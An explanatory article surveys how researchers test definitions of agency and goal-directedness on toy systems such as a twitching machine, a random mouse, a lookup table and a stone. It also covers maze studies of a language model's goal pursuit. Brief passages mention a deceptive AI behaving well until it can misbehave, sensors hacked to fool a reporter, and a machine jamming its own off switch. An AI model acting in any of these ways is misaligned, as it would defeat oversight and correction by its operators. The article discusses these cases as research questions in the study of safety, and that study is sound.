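# Testing definitions of agency and alignment on constant, random, lookup-table and actionless systems

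## The four test systems and how the check is run

AI safety researchers, especially in the theoretical branch called agent foundations, try to define exactly what makes a system an agent, what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and what it means for a system to accept correction from the people who run it (corrigibility). Much of the worry about harm from AI depends on whether a system pursues goals, so a bad definition can seriously weaken an argument about that harm. These definitions are hard to judge on the systems people care about most, because those systems are complicated and researchers disagree about them. A common first check is to apply the definition to a system so simple that the answer seems obvious in advance. Four such systems come up repeatedly: one that always does the same thing, one that acts at random, one that looks up its actions in a giant table, and one that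 has no choice of action.

No named, fixed standard prescribes these four systems. The practice of checking definitions against such cases appears in mentors' questions, in the properties that authors prove about their own definitions, and in published lists of cases. For example, the wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* includes humans, natural selection, a thermostat, a bottlecap and an agent that always twitches in its list of "examples to check against".

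Suppose a student defines an agent as anything that maximises some utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every way events could go, higher for better, and a maximiser acts to make the expected number as large as possible. The supervisor asks about a machine that only twitches. The student never meant to call that an agent, but the definition includes it, because a utility function can assign 1 to exactly the twitches the machine makes and 0 to anything else, and no other behaviour could do better by that function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a twitching creature.

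The twitching machine is a false positive because it satisfies the definition but should not. A false negative is a clear agent that fails to satisfy the definition. The student's problem is bigger than one false positive, though, because the same trick works on anything. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe counts as a perfect maximiser if you assign 1 to all the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others it might have had. A definition that everything satisfies, or that nothing satisfies, is vacuous because it cannot separate one system from another.

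### A mouse and some cheese

All of this is easier to see in an example small enough to write down completely, such as the one *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses to introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one predicts a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In the example, a mouse starts in the centre of a grid, and a block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right and either gets the cheese or misses it.

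The mouse's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses nearly the same definition but includes the agent's own past actions in the history, which makes no difference here because the mouse makes only one observation and one move. Its policy is therefore two numbers, the probability of moving left when the cheese is on the left and the probability of moving left when the cheese is on the right. In the four deterministic policies, each number is either 0 or 1. In the uniformly random policy, both are 1/2.

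| Policy | Chance of moving left, cheese on the left | Chance of moving left, cheese on the right | Gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | 1 | 0 | always |
| Away | 0 | 1 | never |
| Always left | 1 | 1 | half the time |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | half the time |
| Uniformly random | 1/2 | 1/2 | half the time |

If the two numbers are *a* and *b*, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. When *a* equals *b*, the mouse's move does not depend on where the cheese is, and it gets the cheese half the time. Counting meals alone therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that always goes left from one that decides by tossing a coin.

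### The four systems in the maze

A constant policy takes the same action whatever it observes. In the maze, the constant policies are "always left" and "always right". Constant is a stronger condition than deterministic. The "towards" policy is deterministic but not constant, because its move depends on where the cheese is.

The uniformly random policy picks every action with equal probability at every step. It is easy to confuse with a randomly drawn policy, which is a deterministic policy chosen once at random and then kept. Before the policy is drawn, the probability that the mouse goes left on a single trial is 1/2 in both cases. The difference shows over repeated trials. If the mouse is run ten times, with the cheese on each side at least once, a mouse with a randomly drawn policy does the same thing every time the cheese is on a given side. A mouse with the uniformly random policy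 is that consistent with probability 1/256. A randomly drawn policy has a one in four chance of being "towards", which anybody would call goal-directed, so a definition that counts some randomly drawn policies as agents is not necessarily wrong.

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* scores a policy by dividing its probability under one procedure by its probability under a baseline draw of policies. The procedure draws a reward function, favouring simple ones, and then draws a policy that is optimal for it. A rough version for the maze would toss a coin between a reward for getting the cheese and a reward for missing it, and use an even draw from the four deterministic policies as the baseline. "Towards" and "away" would each come up half the time, against a quarter in the baseline, and so score 2. The constant policies would score 0. This version gives no score to the uniformly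 random policy, which is not one of the four, so anyone who tested the score on "a random policy" would need to say whether they meant a policy that acts at random or a deterministic policy drawn at random.

A lookup table stores an action for every possible input history and computes nothing else. For the mouse, it is a card with two lines, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. There are four such cards, one for each deterministic policy, so the table adds no new behaviours, only another way of producing them. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) introduces the lookup table as a device that could act as if it had learned how its world works without modelling anything, then argues that no such table is feasible in complex settings. It is feasible in the maze because it needs only two entries.

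The last system has no actions. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace the mouse with the Cheese-Craving Stone, which can only stay where it is. If "stay" counts as its one action, the stone has exactly one policy, which is constant, uniformly random (one action out of one), and both the best and the worst available. If the set of actions is empty, the stone has no policy, because probabilities over no actions cannot add up to 1. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse in a grid without cheese. Unlike the stone, this mouse can move, but its moves don't affect the result. Many definitions still treat the two cases alike.

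### The steps

1. State the definition's free choices: the class of utility functions it allows, the language in which it describes the system, and the environment.
2. Write down a verdict for each test system, meaning the answer the definition ought to give.
3. Work out the answer the definition does give.
4. Compare the two.
5. Where they differ, repair the definition, revise the verdict, or narrow the range of systems to which the definition applies.

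The check starts with the free choices because they often determine the result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this by defining the supposed goal over chosen features of the world, called target variables, and leaving the actions out. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative, but this requires choosing a language for measuring complexity, and that choice must also be declared.

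The way a system is described can affect whether it counts as an agent, even under a definition that doesn't measure complexity. An earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues identifies agents as systems that adapt to changes in the mechanisms of their environment, and applying it requires someone to label which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues drew the mouse's world with and without those labels. Under the definition, one drawing contained an agent and the other did not, although the causal structure was essentially the same.

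A test's result can depend on the environment. Levine gives the example of a thermostat whose output is rewired from a heater to an air conditioner, so that it chills the room it used to warm. Whether the thermostat passes a test for pursuing a temperature depends on whether the test includes the rewired room.

This example applies the steps to the student's definition twice. In the first run, utility functions may depend on anything, including the mouse's moves. In the second, they may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, and they must assign different utilities to the two outcomes.

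| System | Verdict | Any utility function | Cheese only, no indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes towards the cheese | agent | agent | agent |
| Mouse that always goes left | not an agent | agent | not an agent |
| Uniformly random mouse | not an agent | agent | not an agent |
| Card with the "towards" rule | disputed | agent | agent |
| Stone | not an agent | agent | agent |

Every system passes on the first run. The uniformly random mouse needs a slightly different kind of utility function from the twitching machine, because a coin toss is not optimal if one move has strictly higher utility than the other. A function that assigns the same number to everything works, since every policy maximises it. Ruling out indifference and tying utility to the cheese removes both the constant and the random mouse, because each eats the cheese half the time, while a mouse following "towards"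 always eats it and one following "away" never does.

The stone still meets the repaired definition because its only policy is automatically the best one available. A further condition, that some other available policy would do worse, excludes it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related property for MEG, that it is zero for any utility function the system's decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this property may already exclude the stone.

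The repaired definition also introduces a false negative that none of the four systems reveals. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Most people would say that this mouse is after the cheese, but under the repaired definition it is not an agent, because it could do better. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure avoids the problem by comparing the mouse with models at every level of competence. To catch mistakes of this sort, someone running the check needs to add at least one system that should count as an agent.

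The other two responses in step 5 are legitimate but easier to abuse. A researcher might revise her verdict on the card with the "towards" rule, deciding that anything that reliably gets the cheese is goal-directed, whatever it is made of. Or she might restrict the definition to systems with at least two actions, so that it gives no answer for the stone instead of a wrong one. Used freely, these responses can protect any definition from any counterexample. Writing the verdicts down beforehand at least makes each change visible.

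### Agency, safety and the right answer for a stone

The verdicts in the table apply only to definitions of agency. A stone should usually fail a definition of agency, but it may properly satisfy a definition of safety, because it does not resist being switched off.

An inert system such as a stone meets only one of the two clauses of the condition in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The paper concerns the shutdown problem, which is how to train advanced agents that will not resist shutdown. The first clause requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which shutdown comes after the same length of time. The second requires it to lack a preference between any two trajectories in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time. A stone has no preferences, so it fails the first clause and meets the second. If the aim were only to pick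 out systems that do not care when they shut down, the second clause would be enough, and the stone would be a correct positive. The first clause is included because the proposal is for training agents that do something.

Testing a definition of safety takes more care with constant policies than with stones. A machine that sits idle whatever it observes is harmless in most settings, but no definition should classify a machine as safe if it always jams its own off switch. Anyone running the check for safety therefore has to specify the action as well as the type of system.

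For proposals that return a number instead of a yes or no, the verdict is a value or a ranking. MacDermott and colleagues require that goal-directedness be lowest for actions chosen completely at random and highest for uniquely optimal ones, and they prove that MEG meets both requirements.

### Behavioural and structural definitions

Whether the card with the "towards" rule can fail depends on what the definition takes into account. A behavioural definition depends only on the policy. A structural definition, which many authors call "mechanistic", depends on the internal workings that produce the behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the difference with finite automata, simple machines that step from state to state as they read input. In a deterministic automaton each input leads to one next state, while a nondeterministic automaton may allow several.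 A deterministic automaton that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic in behaviour and deterministic in mechanism, so it can correctly be classified as either.

A mouse that smells the cheese and works out where to go has the same policy as the lookup table. A behavioural definition takes only the policy as input, so it must return the same answer for both. Anyone who judges that the mouse is an agent and the lookup table is not therefore rules out every behavioural definition, whatever its formula.

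*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency by a system's structure. An agent has goals, memory and a policy generator (a component that produces policies), while an ordinary process has only a program. The paper excludes a Kubernetes operator (software that manages applications on a cluster of computers) because its policy is fixed. By the same reasoning, none of the four test systems is an agent, and neither is a mouse born with the "towards" rule, which many people would want to count as one. The paper presents the definition as a conceptual decomposition and deliberately leaves the details of the policy generator open, so step 3 of the check currently relies on judgement rather than calculation.

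Behavioural measures depend on which situations the system is observed in. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different MEG scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that looking inside the system might work better, though in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable.

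Very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, which is a problem for structural definitions. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals directly from a network's weights, but much weaker evidence against a structural definition that looks for something specific, such as a search through possible plans.

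*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* observes that even a purely structural definition constrains how a system behaves, so its author still has to think about behaviour. If the definition requires only that the system contain a planner, those constraints can be very weak. A machine could contain an excellent planner and still only twitch, because the planner's output isn't connected to anything.

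## The view that simple cases are the data a definition must fit

When a definition disagrees with a judgement about a simple case, a researcher can change either one. Researchers who treat simple cases as data nearly always change the definition. Nobody can run an experiment to find out what agency is, because anyone building an instrument to measure it would need a definition first. But people hold some judgements more firmly than any theory, such as that a stone isn't pursuing anything. A theory that contradicts several of these judgements is probably wrong.

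Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that intuitions play a role in philosophy like that of experimental data in science. On this view, a definition should agree with intuition in most simple and obvious cases, but not necessarily all. A researcher may reject an intuition about one case, just as a physicist may distrust an odd reading, but only if their definition gets most of the other basic cases right.

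Simple cases make better data than realistic ones. If two people disagree about whether a language model is an agent, their disagreement may come from different beliefs about how the model works. In the cheese maze, both can see the whole policy, so they can only disagree about the definition or the verdict. One clear counterexample is also enough to refute a definition, because a definition must hold for every system.

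Philosophers have objected to this kind of evidence, and the title of *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* states one objection. The data are also less fixed than instrument readings. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as intuition pump*, describe how the philosopher Daniel Dennett tested both intuitions and concepts and adjusted them in light of empirical findings. A supporter of the view can accept this and still hold that the verdict on the stone is unlikely to change.

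### How theorists use toy examples

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), Mark Xu says theorists use thought experiments, toy examples and computations as empirical researchers use data, to explore, form a hypothesis and then try to falsify it. Theorists decide what they want to happen in realistic cases, work out what that implies for cases simple enough to do by hand, write a general rule that gives the right answers in those simple cases, and then search for a case where the rule goes wrong. Xu would start to worry after about three days on any one step, because the feedback comes from moving between them.

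Xu's example comes from the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when its sensors may be misleading. Two cameras, *x* and *y*, watch a diamond. Let *d* mean that the diamond is there, and let *h*<sub>x</sub> and *h*<sub>y</sub> mean that someone has hacked the corresponding camera. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

*x* = *d* OR *h*<sub>x</sub>

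*y* = *d* OR *h*<sub>y</sub>

The task is to find a rule that correctly answers whether the diamond is there. The rule "*d*" is clearly right. The rule "*x* AND *y*" is clearly wrong, because both cameras would still show the diamond if a thief took it and hacked them. Xu is less sure about a third rule, "*d*, and nobody has hacked either camera", and leaves it as a question. The two clear verdicts are enough to reject any method that picks "*x* AND *y*".

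Now suppose that a single hack, *h*, affects both cameras, so that *x* and *y* both equal *d* OR *h*. The letters *d* and *h* play the same part in these equations, so no method can determine from them which one stands for the diamond. Xu's next step is to ask what structure the real situation has that the toy version lost, rather than to conclude that the real problem is impossible. A simple case can therefore be bad data if the simplification removed what the answer depends on. The one-move maze has this weakness when the question is whether a mouse's policy is uniformly random or randomly drawn.

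Xu also suggests checking the verdicts themselves by writing the same case in two forms. "*a* AND *b*" is logically the same as "NOT (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*)", so anyone who intuitively judges the two differently has not yet reached a usable verdict.

### Five tests from the literature

A literature review of goal-directedness that takes up Kosoy's analogy collected the intuitions that recur in earlier work and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition:

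- **Goals.** The possible goals cannot be the set of all utility functions. They must be a narrower set, or something else altogether, such as goals built from the system's own concepts.
- **Explanation.** The definition should provide a way to explain a system by its goals. The more goal-directed the system, the more this explanation should improve on a mechanical one.
- **Generalization.** More goal-directed systems should adapt better to changes in their environment.
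- **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems should pursue goals over longer timescales. The reviewers found this intuition mostly in work on AI alignment. Psychologists and philosophers generally count short-sighted goals too.
- **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but its efficiency in moving towards the goal should rise with goal-directedness. A bad chess player is still trying to win.

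The student's first definition in the previous section, which allowed any utility function, fails the test about goals outright. The other four tests mostly concern trends, so a researcher needs at least two systems to apply them. To test generalization, one might move the cheese and compare the mouse that goes towards it with the mouse that always goes left. Only the first changes direction, so it should get the higher score.

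The reviewers extracted these tests from the literature to force a discussion of each point, not to set requirements, and they did not necessarily share the intuitions behind them. One of them explained this in objecting to a newsletter summary that presented the tests as properties that "should be true" of a goal-directed system.

The reviewers tried the tests on several proposals, including one of Kosoy's own. Under Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some utility function *U*, and some set of prior beliefs ζ about the world, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

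*K*(π′) ≥ *K*(*U*) + *D*(ζ) + *g*

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and *D*(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple worlds. Roughly, any program that matches the policy's performance must be at least *g* bits longer than a description of the goal and beliefs.

The twitching machine scores low on this measure, whatever utility function anyone invents for it. Any policy does at least as well as itself, so the inequality must hold when π′ is π, and *g* can be no larger than *K*(π). A machine that only twitches has a very short program, so *K*(π) is small. A long, arbitrary sequence of twitches needs a long program, but a utility function that rewards exactly that sequence is about as long. The two lengths roughly cancel, so the trick that made the student's definition vacuous gains almost nothing here.

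The definition had mixed results on the reviewers' other tests. They noted that it doesn't mention long-term consequences. But it does tie goal-directedness closely to efficiency, because Kosoy proved that if two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher score also gets higher expected utility.

Some researchers think this approach has the wrong starting point. Rohin Shah, whose posts began much of the debate about goal-directedness, wanted a definition that would help in understanding AI risk. Shah commented on a draft of the review that a definition based on what people mean by goals might reveal little about that risk. Another commenter proposed looking for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and concluding that the arguments are wrong if there isn't one. One of the reviewers replied that it looks extremely hard to show that no definition would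 work. To the reviewer, it seemed easier to formalise the cluster of ideas that people already use and then see whether the arguments hold, though the reviewer admitted that this was a bet on the cluster being representative.

People who want a definition to fit ordinary usage and people who want it to serve arguments about risk have less to disagree about in the simplest cases. Suppose an argument about risk relies on the claim that goal-directed systems tend to seek power. If the definition counts a stone as goal-directed, the stone is a counterexample to that claim, so someone who cares only about risk also has a reason to exclude it. The choice of approach matters more for a system that competently pursues a goal a few seconds ahead. Ordinary usage counts this system as goal-directed, but an argument about takeover may not need to.

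### A mentor's questions

*Joar questions* is a set of public notes in which a mentee answers a mentor's questions about a proposed definition of agency. The mentor, named only as Joar, is apparently Joar Skalse. The notes mention a group in SPAR, a programme that matches mentees with AI safety researchers, and SPAR's spring 2026 project list has Skalse mentoring a project to define mathematically how "agentic" a reward function is.

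A reward function assigns a number to each step a system takes, and training pushes the system to collect as much reward as possible. The mentor's eleven questions are therefore about what a system might pursue. None of them mentions the four test systems, which are ways of behaving: a constant policy, a random policy, a lookup table and a system with no actions.

Several of the questions require the student to decide what kind of property agency is. They include whether agency is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, whether it depends on how the environment works, how much planning the reward function requires, and how much worse a system pursuing it would do if it occasionally took a random action.

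The mentor then asks the student for a few simple environments and reward functions, some that seem agentic and some that don't, and asks whether the definition matches intuition about them. The student must also look for false positives and false negatives. The mentor separately asks the student to explain why the definition is a reasonable formalisation. This is useful because a formula could match a handful of examples by luck.

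Two more questions concern changes to a reward function that make no difference to which policies it favours. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Another is potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state and adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. In the maze, suppose that the cheese pays 1 and missing it pays 0. If Φ is 5 at the start and 0 at the end, shaping turns these rewards into −4 and −5. The cheese is still better by exactly 1, so the mouse has no reason to act differently. But a definition that required an agentic reward function to pay out something positive would change its answer. The mentor asks whether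 the student's definition avoids this.

If the definition applies only within a particular environment, the mentor adds a third change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If a lever drops cheese half the time, a reward of 2 when cheese drops and 0 when it doesn't is equivalent to a reward of 1 for every pull. The two schemes would differ if the lever always worked, so their equivalence depends on the environment.

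The last questions are what fraction of all reward functions satisfies the definition, how that fraction depends on the environment, and what fraction of the reward functions people have written for real training environments satisfies it. Answering them would reveal a definition that lets in almost everything, even if nobody had thought of a counterexample.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, repeats the question about all reward functions almost word for word. The paper also discusses invariance, and its definition, like the one in the notes, combines curiosity and empowerment (roughly, control over future states), so it probably grew out of the same work. A supervisor's questions seem to have shaped its contents.

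Issa Rice's *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists 21 examples, whereas the mentor asks the student to invent cases. Some of the examples are easy to judge, and others are hard, such as a plant, the targeting system on a rocket, and a person whom someone else is imagining. One example, an agent that always twitches, is a constant policy, and another, a bottlecap, serves much the same purpose as the stone. The list has no uniformly random policy. Lookup tables appear only in a separate list of questions to ask about a system, which includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of asking where such an improbable table came from. Rice does not judge the examples, so anyone using them as data has to do that first.

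### What a supervisor gains and what can go wrong

Simple cases appeal to a supervisor mainly because they are quick to use. Asking about a twitching machine takes a few seconds and can expose a flaw that would otherwise surface after months of proofs. The student can also verify the objection without relying on the supervisor's authority, by writing down a utility function that the twitching machine maximises. That leaves little to dispute, whereas the complaint that a definition "feels too broad" invites an argument about taste.

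*MATS Models* describes exercises that a mentor ran in 2022 at MATS, a research training programme in AI alignment. In one, a student explains an abstract idea while a partner keeps demanding more concrete examples. The mentor found that "approximately 100% of people are not annoying enough" in the partner's role. In another, the student pictures an example and "wiggles" whatever the mathematics leaves free, to see whether it can also vary in the example. This would have caught the problem with the student's definition of an agent, which lets utility depend on the mouse's own twitches even though the intuitive picture of a mouse that wants cheese doesn't allow this.

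The same check can turn into patching. Suppose the student excludes the twitching machine by requiring that an agent's actions vary. The supervisor describes a machine that alternates between twitching left and right. The student then requires the actions to depend on observations, and the supervisor describes a machine that twitches left when a light is on and right when it is off. Each patch excludes one machine without addressing why all three seemed wrong, which is that none of them is directed at any result beyond its own twitching. Xu's remedy is to ask how one knew the answer in the original case, and then to try a very similar case. For the twitching machines, this leads towards limiting goals to features of the world outside the machine, as MacDermott and colleagues do with their target variables. *MATS Models* uses patches deliberately. Participants list strategies for alignment,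 how each one fails, how to patch it and how the patch fails, until they see the same obstacle in many places.

The check can also become a formality, because a student who knows that the supervisor will ask about a stone can build a definition around stones. Xu notes a similar problem with algorithms, where a complicated method may succeed only because every example was easy enough for a much simpler one. Building a new case from the definition's own conditions can guard against this. The physicist Richard Feynman tested theorems this way. He imagined an object that met each condition as the mathematicians stated it, then checked whether the conclusion was true of that object. For a definition that requires only a planner inside the system, this method quickly produces the twitching machine with the disconnected planner.

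*MATS Models* advises the person helping a theorist to ask for examples but not to suggest ways the idea could fail, because a vague early idea is easy to destroy or to replace by accident with someone else's. A commenter on *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* worried more broadly that its advice would screen out great work, and pointed out that Darwin spent over a year confused about why species change before arriving at natural selection. Xu presents the method as suited to one kind of research. The sensible compromise is probably to let a student finish stating an idea before testing it on a simple case such as a stone, but to test a definition immediately if it is about to go into a proof.

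The evidence that any of this produces better theorists is anecdotal. Participants told the MATS mentor that they got a lot out of doing each exercise once, but the mentor had no idea whether the skills would last. No controlled study appears to have compared students whose supervisors test definitions this way with those whose supervisors don't.

### Trivial passes in hardware verification

The closest thing to measured evidence comes from engineers who check hardware designs with model checking, in which software determines whether a design meets a formal specification. If the specification requires an acknowledgement after every request, a design in which no request can ever occur meets it. Engineers call such a pass vacuous because it doesn't depend on how the design handles acknowledgements.

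Software can detect many of these passes by changing the specification. If the design still passes when the engineer replaces "an acknowledgement" with something impossible, the part about acknowledgements did not affect the result. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the method as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. They write that such properties often signal problems in the design, its environment or the properties themselves.

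Beer and colleagues, working at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. But in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David, who was one of Beer's co-authors, and Kupferman say that many vacuity results are highly informative while users regard others as meaningless.

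The 20% figure comes from one group's experience and does not carry over to definitions of agency. Unlike a vacuous definition, which is empty for every system, a vacuous specification is empty only for a particular design. But the figure makes trivial passes hard to dismiss as a beginner's mistake, since professional engineers wrote the specifications for designs they knew well. They also had software that could find trivial passes automatically, whereas a supervisor usually has to think of the twitching machine unaided.

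## The view that definitions should be tested on systems that can be built

Some researchers think a definition should be tested on systems that someone could build and might have reason to fear, rather than on stones or twitching machines.

In a series of comments under the literature review that produced the five tests, one reader, apparently the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, preferred buildable examples to thought experiments such as Blockhead and the Chinese room. Blockhead, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined, is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

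Ngo's reasons mostly concern training. In 2021 nobody had a human-level AI to study, so researchers had to ask how goal-directedness might emerge in one. Past behaviour was not enough evidence, because a deceptive system might behave well until it had a chance to misbehave. And if a system turned out to be dangerously goal-directed, its developers would need to know what in its training had caused this. Blockhead is little help with these questions, because no realistic training process would produce it.

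Ngo also disagreed with one of the reviewers, who wanted to find a definition first and then study how training might produce systems that meet it. Ngo thought researchers had to do both together. They would start with a tentative definition, look for examples and counterexamples, adjust the definition, and look again.

Taken literally, the objection rules out few of the usual test systems. Anyone can build a machine that only twitches, a machine that tosses coins, or the two-line card for the cheese maze, and stones already exist. Only a table that covers long histories cannot be built. The objection is stronger if it extends to systems that nobody would deploy, such as the machine that only twitches, because testing a definition on them may reveal little about the systems that people do deploy.

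### Working back from the danger or forward from clear cases

Ngo's comments contributed to a wider argument about where a definition should start. On 19 January 2021, a day after the review, Adam Shimi, one of the reviewers, published a post that is listed in LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* index. In it, Shimi named the two sides of the dispute over whether a definition should serve arguments about risk or fit ordinary usage. The backward approach starts from the arguments and works back to the property they rely on. The forward approach starts from intuitions and moves to the arguments afterwards.

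Shimi had tried the backward approach and given it up. One test was Stephen Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself, since a better system is more likely to reach the goal. The argument works only if goal-directed systems do things that clearly help them reach their goals. But that is more or less what a definition of goal-directedness was supposed to spell out, so working backward brought Shimi back to the original question. Omohundro's argument that such systems will try to become more rational had the same result.

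Ngo replied that this would be a problem only for someone looking for a single fundamental property, which there was no reason to expect. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy either. Ngo preferred to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits, such as making long-term plans. The aim was to find the traits that make an AI much more dangerous but only a little more useful, and then to design training that stops them from arising. A stone has none of the traits, so it would hardly come up in this work.

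Shimi accepted Ngo's point that the distinction between forward and backward was shaky, and agreed with another commenter that a definition could conflict with some intuitions if it worked in the arguments about risk. The remaining disagreement was mostly about method. Shimi still expected to find a core concept that researchers could then adapt to AI safety, much as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern uses philosophers' puzzle cases to formalise a concept like causation and then alters it to suit a particular problem.

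*Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophy paper by Dung, develops an idea similar to Ngo's cluster. Dung gives each system a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. The card with the "towards" rule might have some goal-directedness but no planning, and a researcher could report both without deciding whether the card is an agent.

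None of this proves that agency is too untidy for a general theory. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* pointed out that, on a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a concept can count as a natural kind if it is useful in science, and agency may then qualify as well as many biological concepts do.

### Twenty candidates

In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) argues that safety researchers can do without a precise definition of an agent. The title is a slogan in agent foundations, and Wyeth is about 65% confident that it is wrong. Wyeth compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms. On this view, researchers should work on the particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. Wyeth makes an exception for a few people, including Kosoy, who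 are good at working on the general question directly.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked Wyeth to define an agent and listed twenty candidates. Wyeth said that the category had edge cases like any other, and that it was better to discuss the safety-relevant properties of particular systems than to classify them. Wyeth then answered anyway, "for fun":

| Answer | Candidates |
|---|---|
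| Yes | a rocket that steers by estimating its position from noisy readings, a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog, a human, an alert and focused human, Amazon, a robot arm, Claude 4.2, Claude 4.2 inside an "agentic workflow" app, AIXI |
| Yes, if its software is any good | a humanoid robot |
| Very weakly, or not at all | a thermostat |
| Sort of | a Solomonoff inductor and a logical inductor (two idealised prediction methods), a Szilard engine (an imaginary machine that turns information into work) |
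| Sometimes a useful description | the United Kingdom |
| Rarely a useful description | the membrane of an *E. coli* bacterium, humanity over the last thousand years |
| No | evolution by natural selection |

A strict rule against unbuildable examples would exclude AIXI, one of the clearest positive cases on the list. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, and no computer could run it.

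One objection to Wyeth's view was that people have strong intuitions about agents but get confused when they try to make those intuitions rigorous, and that giving up on rigour is a serious loss for AI safety. Wyeth answered that it matters that much only for safety plans that rely on a precise definition of agency, most of which Wyeth disliked anyway. Someone else asked whether theory could rule out that physics itself is an agent that optimises for paths with the least "action", a quantity physicists use to derive the laws of motion. The reply, apparently also from Wyeth, was that any approach to safety that runs into this question is broken for deeper reasons.

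That response is fair for a plan to make one particular system accept correction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to prove a theorem about all agents. If the definition includes every physical system, the theorem would also have to hold for a falling rock.

Someone can want buildable examples and still seek a general theory. A commenter, apparently Ngo again, argued that the standard theory of agents as maximisers of expected utility has anomalies, and that these are clues to a much better theory. By this argument, physicists before Einstein would have been wrong to study only the confusions about space and time that affected their immediate problems. Wyeth thought safety was more like landing on the moon, where engineers have a fixed target and overcome one obstacle at a time. Another commenter thought the field was at about the stage of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, which came more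 than sixty years before the moon landing.

### Project Telos

Project Telos, a SPAR project, illustrates what testing an existing system requires. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how far GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, pursues a goal given in its prompt. They didn't begin with a formal definition. Each test is supposed to rule out another explanation for the model's success, such as memorisation or a shortcut that works only on one task, as the same group explains in *Introducing Project Telos*.

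The set-up is similar to the cheese maze but larger. The model receives a whole grid as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 to 15 squares a side and from open floors to mazes without loops. They measured how many of its moves were optimal, meaning on a shortest route to the goal.

The share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the mazes. In a maze without loops, only one of the four moves is right at each square, so a uniformly random policy would score 25%, far below the model's worst result of 66.6%.

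Next, the researchers rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. Because the model had already scored far above chance, this result supports the claim that it was pursuing the goal. The result alone would be weak evidence, since a uniformly random policy also does equally well on a grid and its mirror image.

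When the model needed a key to open a locked door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training that keys mean progress in games.

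The researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a model's internal activations. The best probe correctly identified what was in each square about 70% of the time. Its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing.

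Arghal and colleagues used the probes to check whether the model's wrong moves were sensible given its inaccurate map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the map the probe recovered. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

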